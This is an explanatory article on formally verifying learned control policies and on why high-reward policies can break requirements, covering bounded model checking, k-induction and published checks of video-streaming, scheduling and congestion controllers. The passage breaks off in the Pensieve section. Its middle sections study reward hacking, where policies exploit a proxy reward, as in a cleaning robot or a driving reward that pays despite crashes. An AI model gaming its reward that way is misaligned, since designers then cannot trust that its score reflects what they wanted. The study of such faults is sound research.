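# Formal verification of learned policies as a detector of reward and specification bugs

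## What does it mean to formally verify a learned policy?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with the help of software, to determine whether a system meets a written requirement in every situation the requirement covers. Engineers have long applied it to circuits and programs. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, including policies, which are networks that choose a system's actions, such as how fast a computer sends data into the Internet or at which resolution a video player fetches the next few seconds of video. Such a policy consists of numbers adjusted by a training process, so an engineer has no lines of code to review, and the usual evidence that it works is a good score in training and in tests. Verification also checks all the inputs that a requirement covers, including those nobody thought to test. Researchers have used it to find policies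 that score well but break simple requirements. Those findings leave open whether verification is mainly useful for certifying policies or for exposing faults in the designers' rewards and specifications.

### Policies, rewards and networks

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker, the agent, by trial and score. At each time step t the agent observes a state sₜ of its environment and selects an action aₜ. It then receives a reward rₜ, a single number. The designer writes the reward function, which is the rule that computes this number. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and training looks for a policy that maximises the expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards over a run:

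R = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1

The E is an average over everything random in the environment. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

*Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) describes a video streaming system in which the action is the resolution of the next chunk. The state includes the seconds of video in the player's buffer, the download times of the latest chunks and the number of chunks remaining. The reward rises with picture quality and falls when playback stalls or the resolution fluctuates. This setup contains no explicit rule such as "do not drop to low resolution when every recent download was fast". The designer may hope that the reward leads to such behaviour, but somebody has to write the requirement separately.

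In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which is made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants.

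Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, give a toy network that is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. On the input (1, 1) it computes:

- first hidden layer: ReLU(1 + 2 + 1) = 4 and ReLU(−5 + 1 + 2) = ReLU(−2) = 0
- second hidden layer: ReLU(−2·4 + 1) = ReLU(−7) = 0 and ReLU(3·4 − 3) = 9
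- output: 0 − 2·9 = −18

If this were a policy, the sign of the output might determine whether a sender raises or lowers its rate, and −18 would clearly mean lowering it.

### Checking a single decision

A verification query consists of the network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. The verifier, or solver, looks for an input x for which both P(x) and Q(N(x)) hold. By convention Q describes the failure, so the user writes it as the negation of the requirement. SAT (short for satisfiable) means that such an input exists and the network violates the requirement, and the solver returns the input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the requirement holds for every input that P allows.

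Suppose the toy network's output is required to be positive for every input. Then P places no restriction on the input, and Q is "the output is 0 or less". The input (1, 1) produces an output of −18, which satisfies Q, so the answer is SAT and the network violates the requirement.

An UNSAT answer takes more work to establish, because it covers infinitely many inputs. Eliyahu and colleagues also require the toy network's output to stay below 10 whenever both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Testing individual inputs cannot prove this, but bounding the neurons' values can. In the first hidden layer, the second neuron computes −5 times the first input, plus the second input, plus 2, which is at most 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. In the second hidden layer, the first neuron adds a constant of 1 to this value, and its other incoming weight is negative, so it cannot exceed 9. The output is that neuron minus twice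 another neuron that is never negative, so it cannot exceed 9 either. The query for an allowed input with output 10 or more is therefore UNSAT.

In larger networks, bounds this loose often can't determine whether the property holds, and then the solver has to reason by cases. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0. Once every ReLU has a fixed case, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, handles those efficiently. But n ReLUs allow 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

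*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this splitting in practice. It gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches one by one, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive branch only after correcting the same ReLU five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on all variables, which often shows whether a ReLU is active or inactive without a split. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined all the rest. Reluplex answered all eight simple queries in a test with a four-hour limit per query, while the best of the five general-purpose solvers tested answered three.

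Their test case also shows why formal verification is useful. The networks came from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work on such systems had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but because a network's inputs vary continuously, even that many tests can miss faults between the tested points.

### Checking a run of many decisions

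A policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. Many useful requirements concern these sequences of steps, or runs, and to state them the user must describe the system around the network. In the framework of Eliyahu and colleagues, a state x is one possible input to the network. The user writes a condition I(x) that marks the states in which a run may start, and a relation T(x, x′) that holds when state x′ can follow state x. T is the environment model, and it must account for both the action the network selects in x and the ways the world might respond.

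Their running example is congestion control, which means deciding how fast a computer should send data so that it uses the available capacity without clogging the network. The policy's input is a short history of delays and losses. After each decision, the oldest entry drops out, the others move up one place, and a new entry is added at the end. So under T, x′ can follow x only if it contains x's history updated in this way.

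Requirements on runs come in two kinds. A safety requirement rules out bad states, such as the sender keeping or raising its rate when losses are very high. A liveness requirement is that something good must eventually happen, such as the sender speeding up at some point if conditions stay excellent. A finite run that reaches a bad state is enough to refute a safety requirement. Refuting a liveness requirement takes an endless run without any good state, and the practical way to show one is to find a loop, a run that returns to an earlier state without meeting a good state on the way. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. Bourke (2023), in *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems*, notes that "the temperature eventually exceeds 10" is a liveness requirement, while "it exceeds 10 within 5 minutes" is a safety requirement. Eliyahu and colleagues use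 a similar device, bounded liveness, which looks for runs that end in a long enough stretch without a good state. This helps when a counter in the state prevents the system from ever returning to exactly the same state.

Bounded model checking searches for violations within a fixed number of states, k. With B(x) for "x is a bad state", the query for a safety requirement is:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ( B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ) )

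The question is whether some sequence of k states starts in an allowed initial state, moves only by allowed steps, and contains at least one bad state. For a liveness requirement, the sequence must instead contain no good states, and its last state must equal an earlier one.

A solver for neural networks takes one network and one pair of conditions, so Eliyahu and colleagues combine k copies of the policy, one for each step of the run, into a single large network. The input condition P requires the first copy's input to be an initial state and each later input to follow from the one before according to T. The output condition Q holds if at least one of the states is bad.

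They illustrate this with the toy network and k = 3. The three copies of the network have six inputs and three outputs in total. When the output is positive, each input may rise by up to ½ at the next step, and otherwise each may fall by up to ½. From (1, 1), where the output is −18, the next pair of inputs must therefore lie between ½ and 1. The requirement is again that the output stay below 10. The earlier bound shows that no pair of inputs in the range gives an output above 9, so the requirement holds at k = 3 and at every other length. A bound like this seldom settles the question for other policies. In general, an UNSAT answer at k = 3 doesn't rule out a violation at the fourth state, so the user raises k for as long as time and memory allow.

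*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced bounded model checking long before anyone tried it on learned policies. The method was known early on for finding errors. In *Bounded Model Checking*, Cimatti (2003) credits it with catching many logical errors in complex systems that competing methods could not handle.

### Proofs for runs of any length

k-induction extends the bounded check above so that it can prove a safety requirement for runs of every length. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck describe the method for finite state machines in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*. The base case is the bounded check itself, which tests whether any run from an initial state reaches a bad state within its first k states. The inductive step drops the initial condition and tests whether k acceptable states in a row, starting from any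 state, can be followed by a bad one. If both queries are UNSAT, the requirement always holds, because the first bad state in any run would have to follow k acceptable ones.

Letting the inductive step start in any state allows the proof to cover runs of any length, but it can also make the proof fail when the requirement holds. Sheeran and colleagues use the example of a three-bit circuit that passes a single 1 around a ring, from (1,0,0) to (0,1,0) to (0,0,1) and back to (1,0,0). Suppose the requirement is that the circuit never enter the state (1,1,0). The requirement holds because the circuit always has exactly one bit set. Yet with k = 1 the inductive step fails, because the acceptable state (1,0,1) leads straight to (1,1,0). With k = 2 it fails again, through (0,1,1) and (1,0,1). The circuit never reaches either of these states, but the inductive step does not rule them out. With k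 = 3 the proof succeeds, because only (1,1,0) itself leads to (0,1,1), so no chain of three acceptable states ends in the forbidden one. A SAT answer to the inductive step is thus inconclusive when the sequence starts in a state that the system may never reach, and a larger k may resolve the question.

Sheeran and colleagues showed that the procedure always reaches an answer for finite-state machines if it considers only sequences without repeated states. That guarantee doesn't apply to a policy with real-valued inputs, because it has infinitely many states.

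Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought k-induction to learned policies. For liveness, their query checks whether any k consecutive states, from any starting state, can all fail to be good. An UNSAT result means that every run must reach a good state within k steps, which is a stronger guarantee than reaching one eventually. Their tool alternates between a bounded check, which can refute the requirement, and an induction query, which can prove it. If neither gives a verdict, the tool increases k by one and repeats both.

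### When the environment model allows too much

All of this depends on T, and nobody can write down exactly how the Internet will respond to a change in sending rate. Where Eliyahu and colleagues cannot capture the environment exactly, they over-approximate it, meaning that T includes every step the real system can take and may also include steps it never takes.

A proof still holds if the model allows steps that the real system never takes. The model's runs include all the real runs, so if none of them violates the requirement, no real run does. A counterexample may not be real, because the violating run may use one of the extra steps. In the congestion example, a model that leaves the newest entry of the history free would let the solver choose delays that jump up and down as they never would on a real connection. Such a counterexample is spurious, so someone has to judge whether each violating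 run could really happen. If the model instead omits steps that do occur, its counterexamples may be real, but its proofs don't cover the actual system.

Amir and colleagues also over-approximate on purpose, to save work. They let the user remove input fields that seem irrelevant to the requirement before trying the proof. Any proof found this way also holds for the full system. If the attempt fails, the tool goes back to the original query.

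### What it costs

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method for such problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Kazak and colleagues note that the problem is at least decidable, which is often not true of verifying ordinary programs. Verifying one decision by a network of n ReLUs can require on the order of 2ⁿ cases. A run of k decisions needs k copies of the network, which raises the worst case to 2ᵏⁿ. For a policy with 48 neurons, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ cases for one decision and about 2 × 10⁷² for five.

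Solvers rarely come near the worst case, but the growth is real. Amir and colleagues proved one liveness requirement on a 48-neuron congestion controller with k = 2 in a few seconds, and a second one on the same controller with k = 5 in about four and a half hours. (The requirements differ, so the number of steps need not account for the whole gap.)

Verification is feasible for many computer-systems policies because their networks are small. Eliyahu and colleagues list published examples with 20, 48 and 384 neurons, and only a few with more than a thousand. They suggest that the networks can be small because human experts choose a handful of meaningful inputs, whereas a vision system has to interpret raw pixels. These inputs also make requirements easier to write, since "packet loss is high" is a condition on a few numbers. Eliyahu and colleagues' method covers only deterministic policies,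 which always take the same action in the same state, and feedforward networks, which have no internal memory. The networks must also be built from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLUs.

### From Reluplex to the present tools

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, which had 300 ReLUs each. These networks had the form of policies, but they stood in for a large lookup table and had not learned from a reward. Marabou began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues combined Marabou with bounded model checking in Verily, to their knowledge the first framework for formally verifying deep reinforcement learning. Eliyahu and colleagues developed its successor, whiRL, and Amir and colleagues added k-induction in whiRL 2.0. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newer search procedure has replaced Reluplex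 as Marabou's default, and that Marabou can now issue a certificate for an UNSAT answer, which a separate program checks.

By 2026 the field had become much wider than this one family of tools. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) judge that tools for checking a single decision are the most mature. They find no standard benchmarks for checking whole runs, and scale is still the main obstacle. In their comparison on single decisions, methods that propagate bounds through the network, a refined form of the hand calculation above, outpaced exact solvers as the number of queries grew. Newer methods try to map the whole region of inputs on which a policy fails, whereas older solvers return one counterexample. On one collision avoidance benchmark, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method covered about 90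 per cent of the region in 0.3 seconds, with a small error. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, remain hard for all these approaches, partly because their operations are not piecewise linear.

Marzari and colleagues suggest bound-based methods for certifying that a policy behaves safely throughout a neighbourhood of states. They recommend solvers in the Reluplex tradition for debugging, when the user wants a concrete counterexample to find out what went wrong.

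## Why can a policy earn high reward and still violate a requirement?

When a verifier finds a violation in a policy that scored well, it is natural to suspect the reward. Training found behaviour that earns a high return, so perhaps the designer rewarded the wrong thing. This suspicion leads to an argument that makes two claims. The first is that these violations usually come from a faulty reward or a requirement that the designer never stated. The second is that proving a requirement establishes little about a policy's safety beyond that requirement.

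No one seems to have published a defence of the claim about violations in this general form. A reader might infer it from individual cases, such as the checks of Pensieve, Aurora and DeepRM, three learned controllers for computer systems. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues attribute unsafe behaviour to rare conditions, shifts in the situations a policy meets, and interaction effects, without singling out the reward. Researchers who study rewards come closer to the claim. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) call reward "notoriously hard to specify", but they are not discussing failed verification checks.

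The claim about proofs has clearer support, mostly from warnings. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) trains an agent to explore only within formally verified limits, but warns that correct safety specifications are hard to write, so inexpert users may feel more secure than they should. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) gives an example from robotic surgery. Some of its policies never violated the requirements used in their training, but violated others at a much higher rate. Avoiding one kind of unsafe position may have pushed the robot into another, though the study leaves the explanation open.

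### An average and a rule for every state

The return is an average, and an average can hide rare events. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return of a policy π as a sum over states s and actions a:

J(π) = Σ F(s, a) · R(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. F(s, a) is the visit count, the expected number of times the policy does so, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. These counts add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying them by 1 − γ therefore gives weights d(s, a) that add up to 1, and the average reward per step is:

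(1 − γ) · J(π) = Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a)

A requirement on single decisions does not weight states by how often the policy reaches them, so one bad state among those it covers is enough to violate it.

Suppose a policy earns 1 per step but loses 10 for each violation, and violations occur in one step out of 10,000. Its average reward is 1 − 10/10,000 = 0.999, only 0.1 per cent below the maximum. If violations occur independently, a test of 1,000 steps has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. A violation has no effect on the return if it would occur only in a state the policy never reaches. Abel and colleagues describe two policies that differ only in a state that neither reaches. Both get the same return under every reward function, so if one of them violates a requirement in that state, no change to the reward could make the other score higher.

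*VESPA* (2026) shows the gap between high reward and verified safety in an experiment on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The policies are decision trees and combinations of trees, which are easier to analyse than neural networks. Every step earns a reward until the system enters an unsafe state, so the reward fully covers the safety requirement. From 53 trained policies, the researchers picked six with an average return of at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes, but they could not verify any of the six as safe for 200 steps. They explain that a few start states lead to unsafe runs, which are hidden by the many successful episodes. A policy can even fail during one of the 30 episodes and still be selected, because 29 full episodes and one that ends at step 200 average exactly 490.

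This result counts against the claim about violations, since nothing was missing from the reward. It comes from six policies on a toy task, so we can't infer how often other failed checks have the same cause. The researchers then modified the policies until they could prove more about them. On CartPole this lowered the mean return from 496 to 423, while on another task the mean rose from 84 to 92.

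Sampling and verification can also agree. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained robots to navigate without a map and estimated violations from samples during training. It later verified the finished policies exhaustively against five fixed requirements, and the results matched those from testing.

### When breaking the requirement pays

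In the example with 10,000 steps, a policy that stopped violating the requirement would earn slightly more. A reward fault is different, because better training makes the violation more likely. Suppose a shortcut gains 2 points and carries a 1 per cent risk of a 100-point penalty for breaking a requirement. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the shortcut still gains 1 point on average, and an optimal policy takes it every time. More data won't change this, and the designer would have to raise the penalty above 200 points to make avoiding the shortcut the better choice.

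*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a way to look for this kind of fault without training anything. It compares the returns G of a crash, of staying parked and of a successful drive. If they increase in that order, there is a probability p of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash) = G(parked)

In the paper's illustration, p is 0.25, or one successful drive for every three crashes. If a successful drive covers 1 km and a crash happens halfway, the car travels 0.25/0.75 + 0.5 ≈ 0.83 km per crash. Under this reward, a car that crashes once per kilometre earns more by driving than by staying parked. A designer can compare the 0.83 km figure with the crash rate people would accept.

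### Five causes of a counterexample

A faulty reward is one of five possible causes. Each calls for different evidence, and a counterexample alone rarely provides it.

| Cause | What went wrong | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward fault | A policy that is optimal for the written reward would still violate the requirement | The best compliant policy earns less than the best violating one |
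| Learning fault | The reward favours compliance, but training produced a policy that does not comply | Complying would raise the return, and similar situations were common in training |
| Coverage gap | The situation was rare or absent in training, so the reward hardly shaped behaviour there | Training records contain few or no similar situations |
| Requirement fault | The formal requirement is wrong, too strong, too weak or missing | Experts judge the behaviour in the counterexample acceptable, or find harmful behaviour that passes the check |
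| Model fault | The result depends on an environment model or a network that differs from the real system | The violation disappears when engineers replay it on the real system |

Suppose a video player selects low resolution although all its recent downloads were fast. The reward may penalise changes in resolution so heavily that staying at low resolution earns more than switching up. Or switching up would earn more reward, but the policy didn't learn to do it despite many opportunities in training. Training may also have included hardly any fast connections. If the violation occurs when only one chunk remains and low resolution does no harm, the requirement is too strong. Finally, the solver's counterexample may use a sequence of download times that no real connection produces.

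The causes can occur together, and some produce similar evidence. In the CartPole experiment, the reward favours safe behaviour, so the remaining explanations are a learning fault or a coverage gap. Telling them apart would require knowing how often training started from the states that lead to failure. A requirement that is too weak or missing produces no counterexample, so people discover the problem only when they notice harmful behaviour that passed the check.

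Model faults are a particular problem for policies with internal memory. Marzari and colleagues explain that a verifier for such a policy usually works with an approximate set of memory states, which may include states that no real history could produce. A violation that starts from one of those states is spurious.

An inaccurate training simulator can also look like a faulty reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies cases where one policy scores higher than another in a model of the environment but lower in the real one. For any two policies that a wrong model misranks this way, the paper constructs a wrong reward that misranks the same two in the real environment. So the fact that training favoured the worse policy isn't enough to show that the reward is at fault.

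### Hackable rewards

Several theorems bear on how often a reward and a requirement can come apart. Skalse and colleagues compare a proxy, the reward used in training, with a true reward that captures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then improves the training score and makes the real outcome worse.

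"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner prefers two clean rooms. The paper calls this pair of reward functions hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

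The second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The second proxy scores the first robot higher (1 versus 0.5), although the second robot earns more true reward (1.5 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Among all policies, including randomised ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same return. This is because the return is a linear function of the visit counts. If two linear functions increase in different directions, one rises and the other falls along some direction, and randomising lets a policy move a little way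 in that direction. The result still holds among policies within any fixed distance of the optimum.

Hackability in this sense can't distinguish a faulty reward from a sound one, because almost every useful reward is hackable. Suppose the true reward is −1 for each forbidden action and 0 otherwise, so that it counts violations. Any training reward that also gives credit for completing the task will rank some policies differently, which makes the pair hackable. This is true even when the training reward penalizes violations so heavily that every optimal policy complies.

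The assumptions limit the theorem further. Most policies that verifiers can handle are deterministic, and a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies. For finite policy sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.) A designer's reward and requirement still may not form such a pair. Neither theorem covers policies with real-valued inputs.

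Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of a hackable proxy that is closer to a reward fault. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a policy that is optimal for the proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this less strict definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that its repaired rewards are not hackable. Applying the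 definition to a failed check requires knowing whether the optimal policy would do worse than the existing controller, and a counterexample from an imperfectly trained policy does not show this.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A designer might also fail to find a suitable reward because none exists. Abel and colleagues study this possibility for finite environments, deterministic policies and deterministic Markov rewards. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all others score lower.

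"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks exactly those four above all other policies.

A smaller example shows why. An agent makes one choice in each of two states, and the task is to choose action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other, in either order. Suppose the first choice doesn't affect which state comes next. The return is then f(i) + g(j), where i and j are the two choices. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum M, then:

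[f(1) + g(2)] + [f(2) + g(1)] = 2M

Rearranging the same four terms gives [f(1) + g(1)] + [f(2) + g(2)] = 2M. Neither bracketed sum can exceed M, so both equal M, and the two unacceptable policies are also optimal.

Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in environments with a few states and actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became more varied. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters for controllers that must work under many conditions.

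This inexpressibility alone does not force a violation, because a designer who wants a compliant policy doesn't need every compliant policy to be optimal. On the grid, a reward for each move to the left makes "always left" optimal, and that policy satisfies the requirement. Skalse and colleagues note that for any desired behaviour there is in principle a reward that makes it optimal. For a deterministic policy, the designer can reward the agent whenever it takes the action that policy would take. Doing so requires knowing the right policy in advance, so the result is little help in practice.

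Whether a Markov reward can express a task also depends on how the designer describes the state. If the state records the agent's last move, for example, a Markov reward can penalise each change of direction. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and colleagues themselves later resolved a counterexample by constructing a richer state. It is also unclear how common inexpressible tasks are in practice. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the 2021 theorem rests on one counterexample for each type of task, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three other ways of ranking policies.

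### Requirements on endless runs

The theoretical support for the claim that high-reward policies can violate requirements is strongest for requirements that must hold forever. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who knows the possible states and actions but not the probabilities of moving between states. They prove that for requirements such as "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter a bad state", no discounted reward can guarantee, for all possible probabilities, that its optimal policies maximise the chance of meeting the requirement, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

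The trouble comes from discounting. Take γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 100 for a crash. Option A has a 10 per cent risk of an immediate crash and is safe ever after, so its expected cost is 10. Option B has a 0.1 per cent risk at every step, so a crash is certain sooner or later, but its expected discounted cost is:

100 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 9.1

The optimal policy picks option B, which is certain to crash. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it makes both options worse by the same factor. Raising γ to 0.999 makes option A better in this example, but a hazard of 0.01 per cent per step makes option B optimal again. A designer who knew the hazard could choose γ accordingly.

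This is a fault in the reward, and it can occur even when the designer has stated the requirement correctly. It depends on discounting, and Alur and colleagues show that using the long-run average reward avoids it for these two kinds of requirement, if the reward function has a small memory. For safety, the agent earns 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterward. The long-run average then equals the probability of never violating the requirement.

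*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends this to all requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The memory is necessary for a requirement such as "the car visits a petrol station exactly once". Without it, a single visit has no effect on the long-run average reward, so a car that never stops there earns as much as one that stops once.

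Even specialists have made mistakes when translating requirements into rewards. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues proposed a translation for temporal-logic requirements in 2014, and Hahn and colleagues found cases in 2019 in which it was wrong. Several later methods match the requirement only as their settings approach a limit that no training run can reach.

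Even when a requirement is translated correctly into a reward, learning may not produce a policy that meets it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, make the requirement itself the objective, so there is no separate reward to get wrong. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy with high probability after a known number of interactions, unless a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run meets the requirement. "Never reach state q" fails this condition because a run that has been safe so far may still reach q later.

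In one example, the agent has two actions and usually stays where it is at each step. One action leads to a harmless state with a small probability p, and the other leads with the same probability to q, a state that violates the requirement. The agent doesn't know which is which. In N interactions, its chance of seeing either transition is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in a million and N at 10,000, that is about 1 per cent. If it sees neither, it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong and keeps to that action, it will eventually reach q. A verifier whose environment model includes the rare transition would find this violation easily. The objective was exactly the requirement, so the cause would be a coverage gap.

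## What did verification find in published network controllers?

Most of the failed checks that suggest a flawed reward come from three papers on four learned controllers. In 2019, Kazak and colleagues used Verily to check Pensieve, DeepRM and Custard. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check Pensieve, DeepRM and Aurora, and Amir and colleagues checked the same three with whiRL 2.0. Guy Katz and Michael Schapira co-wrote all three papers. Schapira also helped design Custard and Aurora, so he was partly checking his own work. The papers report proofs as well as violations, and some of their results seem to contradict each other.

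### Four controllers

Pensieve, which Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh published in 2017, runs in a video player. The player downloads a video in chunks of about 4 seconds, and Pensieve chooses the resolution of each chunk. It observes the buffer level, the number of chunks left, the resolution of the last chunk, recent download times and network speeds, and the file size of the next chunk at each resolution.

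The papers call the lowest resolution SD and the highest HD. Pensieve should deliver a sharp picture without letting playback stall.

DeepRM (Mao et al., 2016) schedules jobs on a computing cluster. It observes how much processor capacity and memory is in use, the duration and resource needs of each queued job, and the size of the backlog behind the queue. At each decision it either starts a queued job or waits. Its goal is to complete as many jobs as possible.

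Custard (2018) and Aurora (2019) come from the same five researchers, and both decide how fast a computer sends data. Custard observes a short history of throughput, losses, changes in delay, and its own sending rates and rewards. Aurora uses only three measurements for each recent sending rate. The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the lowest delay so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive, so 1 means no loss and 2 means that half the packets are lost. The latency gradient shows whether the delay is rising or falling. Eliyahu and colleagues gave Aurora the last ten values of each measurement, or 30 inputs. Aurora outputs one number, which raises the sending rate if positive, lowers it if negative, and leaves it unchanged if 0.

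### The networks that the researchers checked

Some of the checked networks differed from the published ones. Custard and Aurora used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function that the solver cannot handle. Kazak and colleagues therefore trained a version of Custard with ReLUs, and Eliyahu and colleagues did the same for Aurora. Both teams say their new network earned rewards similar to the original's, but similar rewards do not guarantee the same decisions.

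Pensieve and DeepRM use a network to give each action a probability, then pick an action at random according to those probabilities. Because whiRL handles only deterministic policies, Eliyahu and colleagues trained versions that always take the top-scoring action.

This change can affect a verdict in either direction. Suppose Pensieve gives SD a probability of 0.4 and two higher resolutions 0.3 each. The altered version always picks SD. If the same probabilities applied to eight decisions in a row, the original would pick SD all eight times with a probability of only 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. Conversely, an action with a probability of 0.1 may never score highest, so a check of the altered version would miss it. The original would still take that action at least once in eight decisions with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. Eliyahu and colleagues note that randomness can keep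 an imperfect policy from getting stuck in bad behaviour.

Kazak and colleagues used the released networks for Pensieve and DeepRM. Even where their requirements match those of Eliyahu and colleagues, the two teams may have checked different weights.

Both teams ask readers to take their negative results with "a grain of salt". Some systems include hand-written sanity checks that override the network when it might act badly, but the verifier examined only the network. The results also depend on the training data and training time. Eliyahu and colleagues add that they had to alter the networks. Neither team rules out that these controllers could meet the requirements with more training or suitable override rules. They say they aimed to show that designers can use verification to check whether training was sufficient.

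### The verdicts side by side

The values of k in the three papers are not directly comparable. Kazak and colleagues give k = 2 for their counterexamples, but describe this as a path of length 1. Eliyahu and colleagues later wrote that all of Verily's checks amounted to verifying a single decision. For DeepRM, Verily's k = 2 and whiRL's k = 1 therefore both refer to checking a single decision.

In the table, "no violation" means the search found none at the stated k, while "proof" means the result holds for runs of every length.

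| Requirement | Kazak and colleagues (Verily) | Eliyahu and colleagues (whiRL) | Amir and colleagues (whiRL 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve makes use of a fast network | Violation, k = 2 | Violation at every k from 2 to 8 | – |
| Pensieve picks SD on a slow network | Violation, k = 2 | No violation, k from 2 to 8 | Proof, k = 1, under added assumptions |
| DeepRM starts one of five small jobs when half the cluster is free | Violation, k = 2 | Unclear | – |
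| DeepRM starts a lone large job when the whole cluster is free | No violation, k = 2 | Unclear | – |
| DeepRM waits when the cluster is full and five small jobs are queued | Violation, k = 2 | Violation, k = 1 | – |
| DeepRM waits when the cluster is full and five large jobs are queued | Violation, k = 2 | Violation, k = 1 | – |
| Custard does not get stuck at a low rate | No violation, k = 2 | – | – |
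| Aurora eventually changes its rate in excellent conditions | – | No violation, k up to 10 | Follows from the next row |
| Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | – | Violation, k = 2 | Proof |
| Aurora lowers its rate at once when losses are high | – | Violation, k = 1 | Violation, k = 1 |
| Aurora eventually lowers its rate when losses stay high | – | No violation, k up to 8 | Proof |

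### Pensieve

Kazak and colleagues checked two situations in which the right choice seemed obvious. In the first, the buffer is well filled, one chunk remains, and all recent chunks were in HD and downloaded in less than 4 seconds each, so Pensieve should choose HD. In the second, the buffer holds less than 4 seconds of video, and all recent chunks took more than 4 seconds each to download even in SD, so Pensieve should choose SD.

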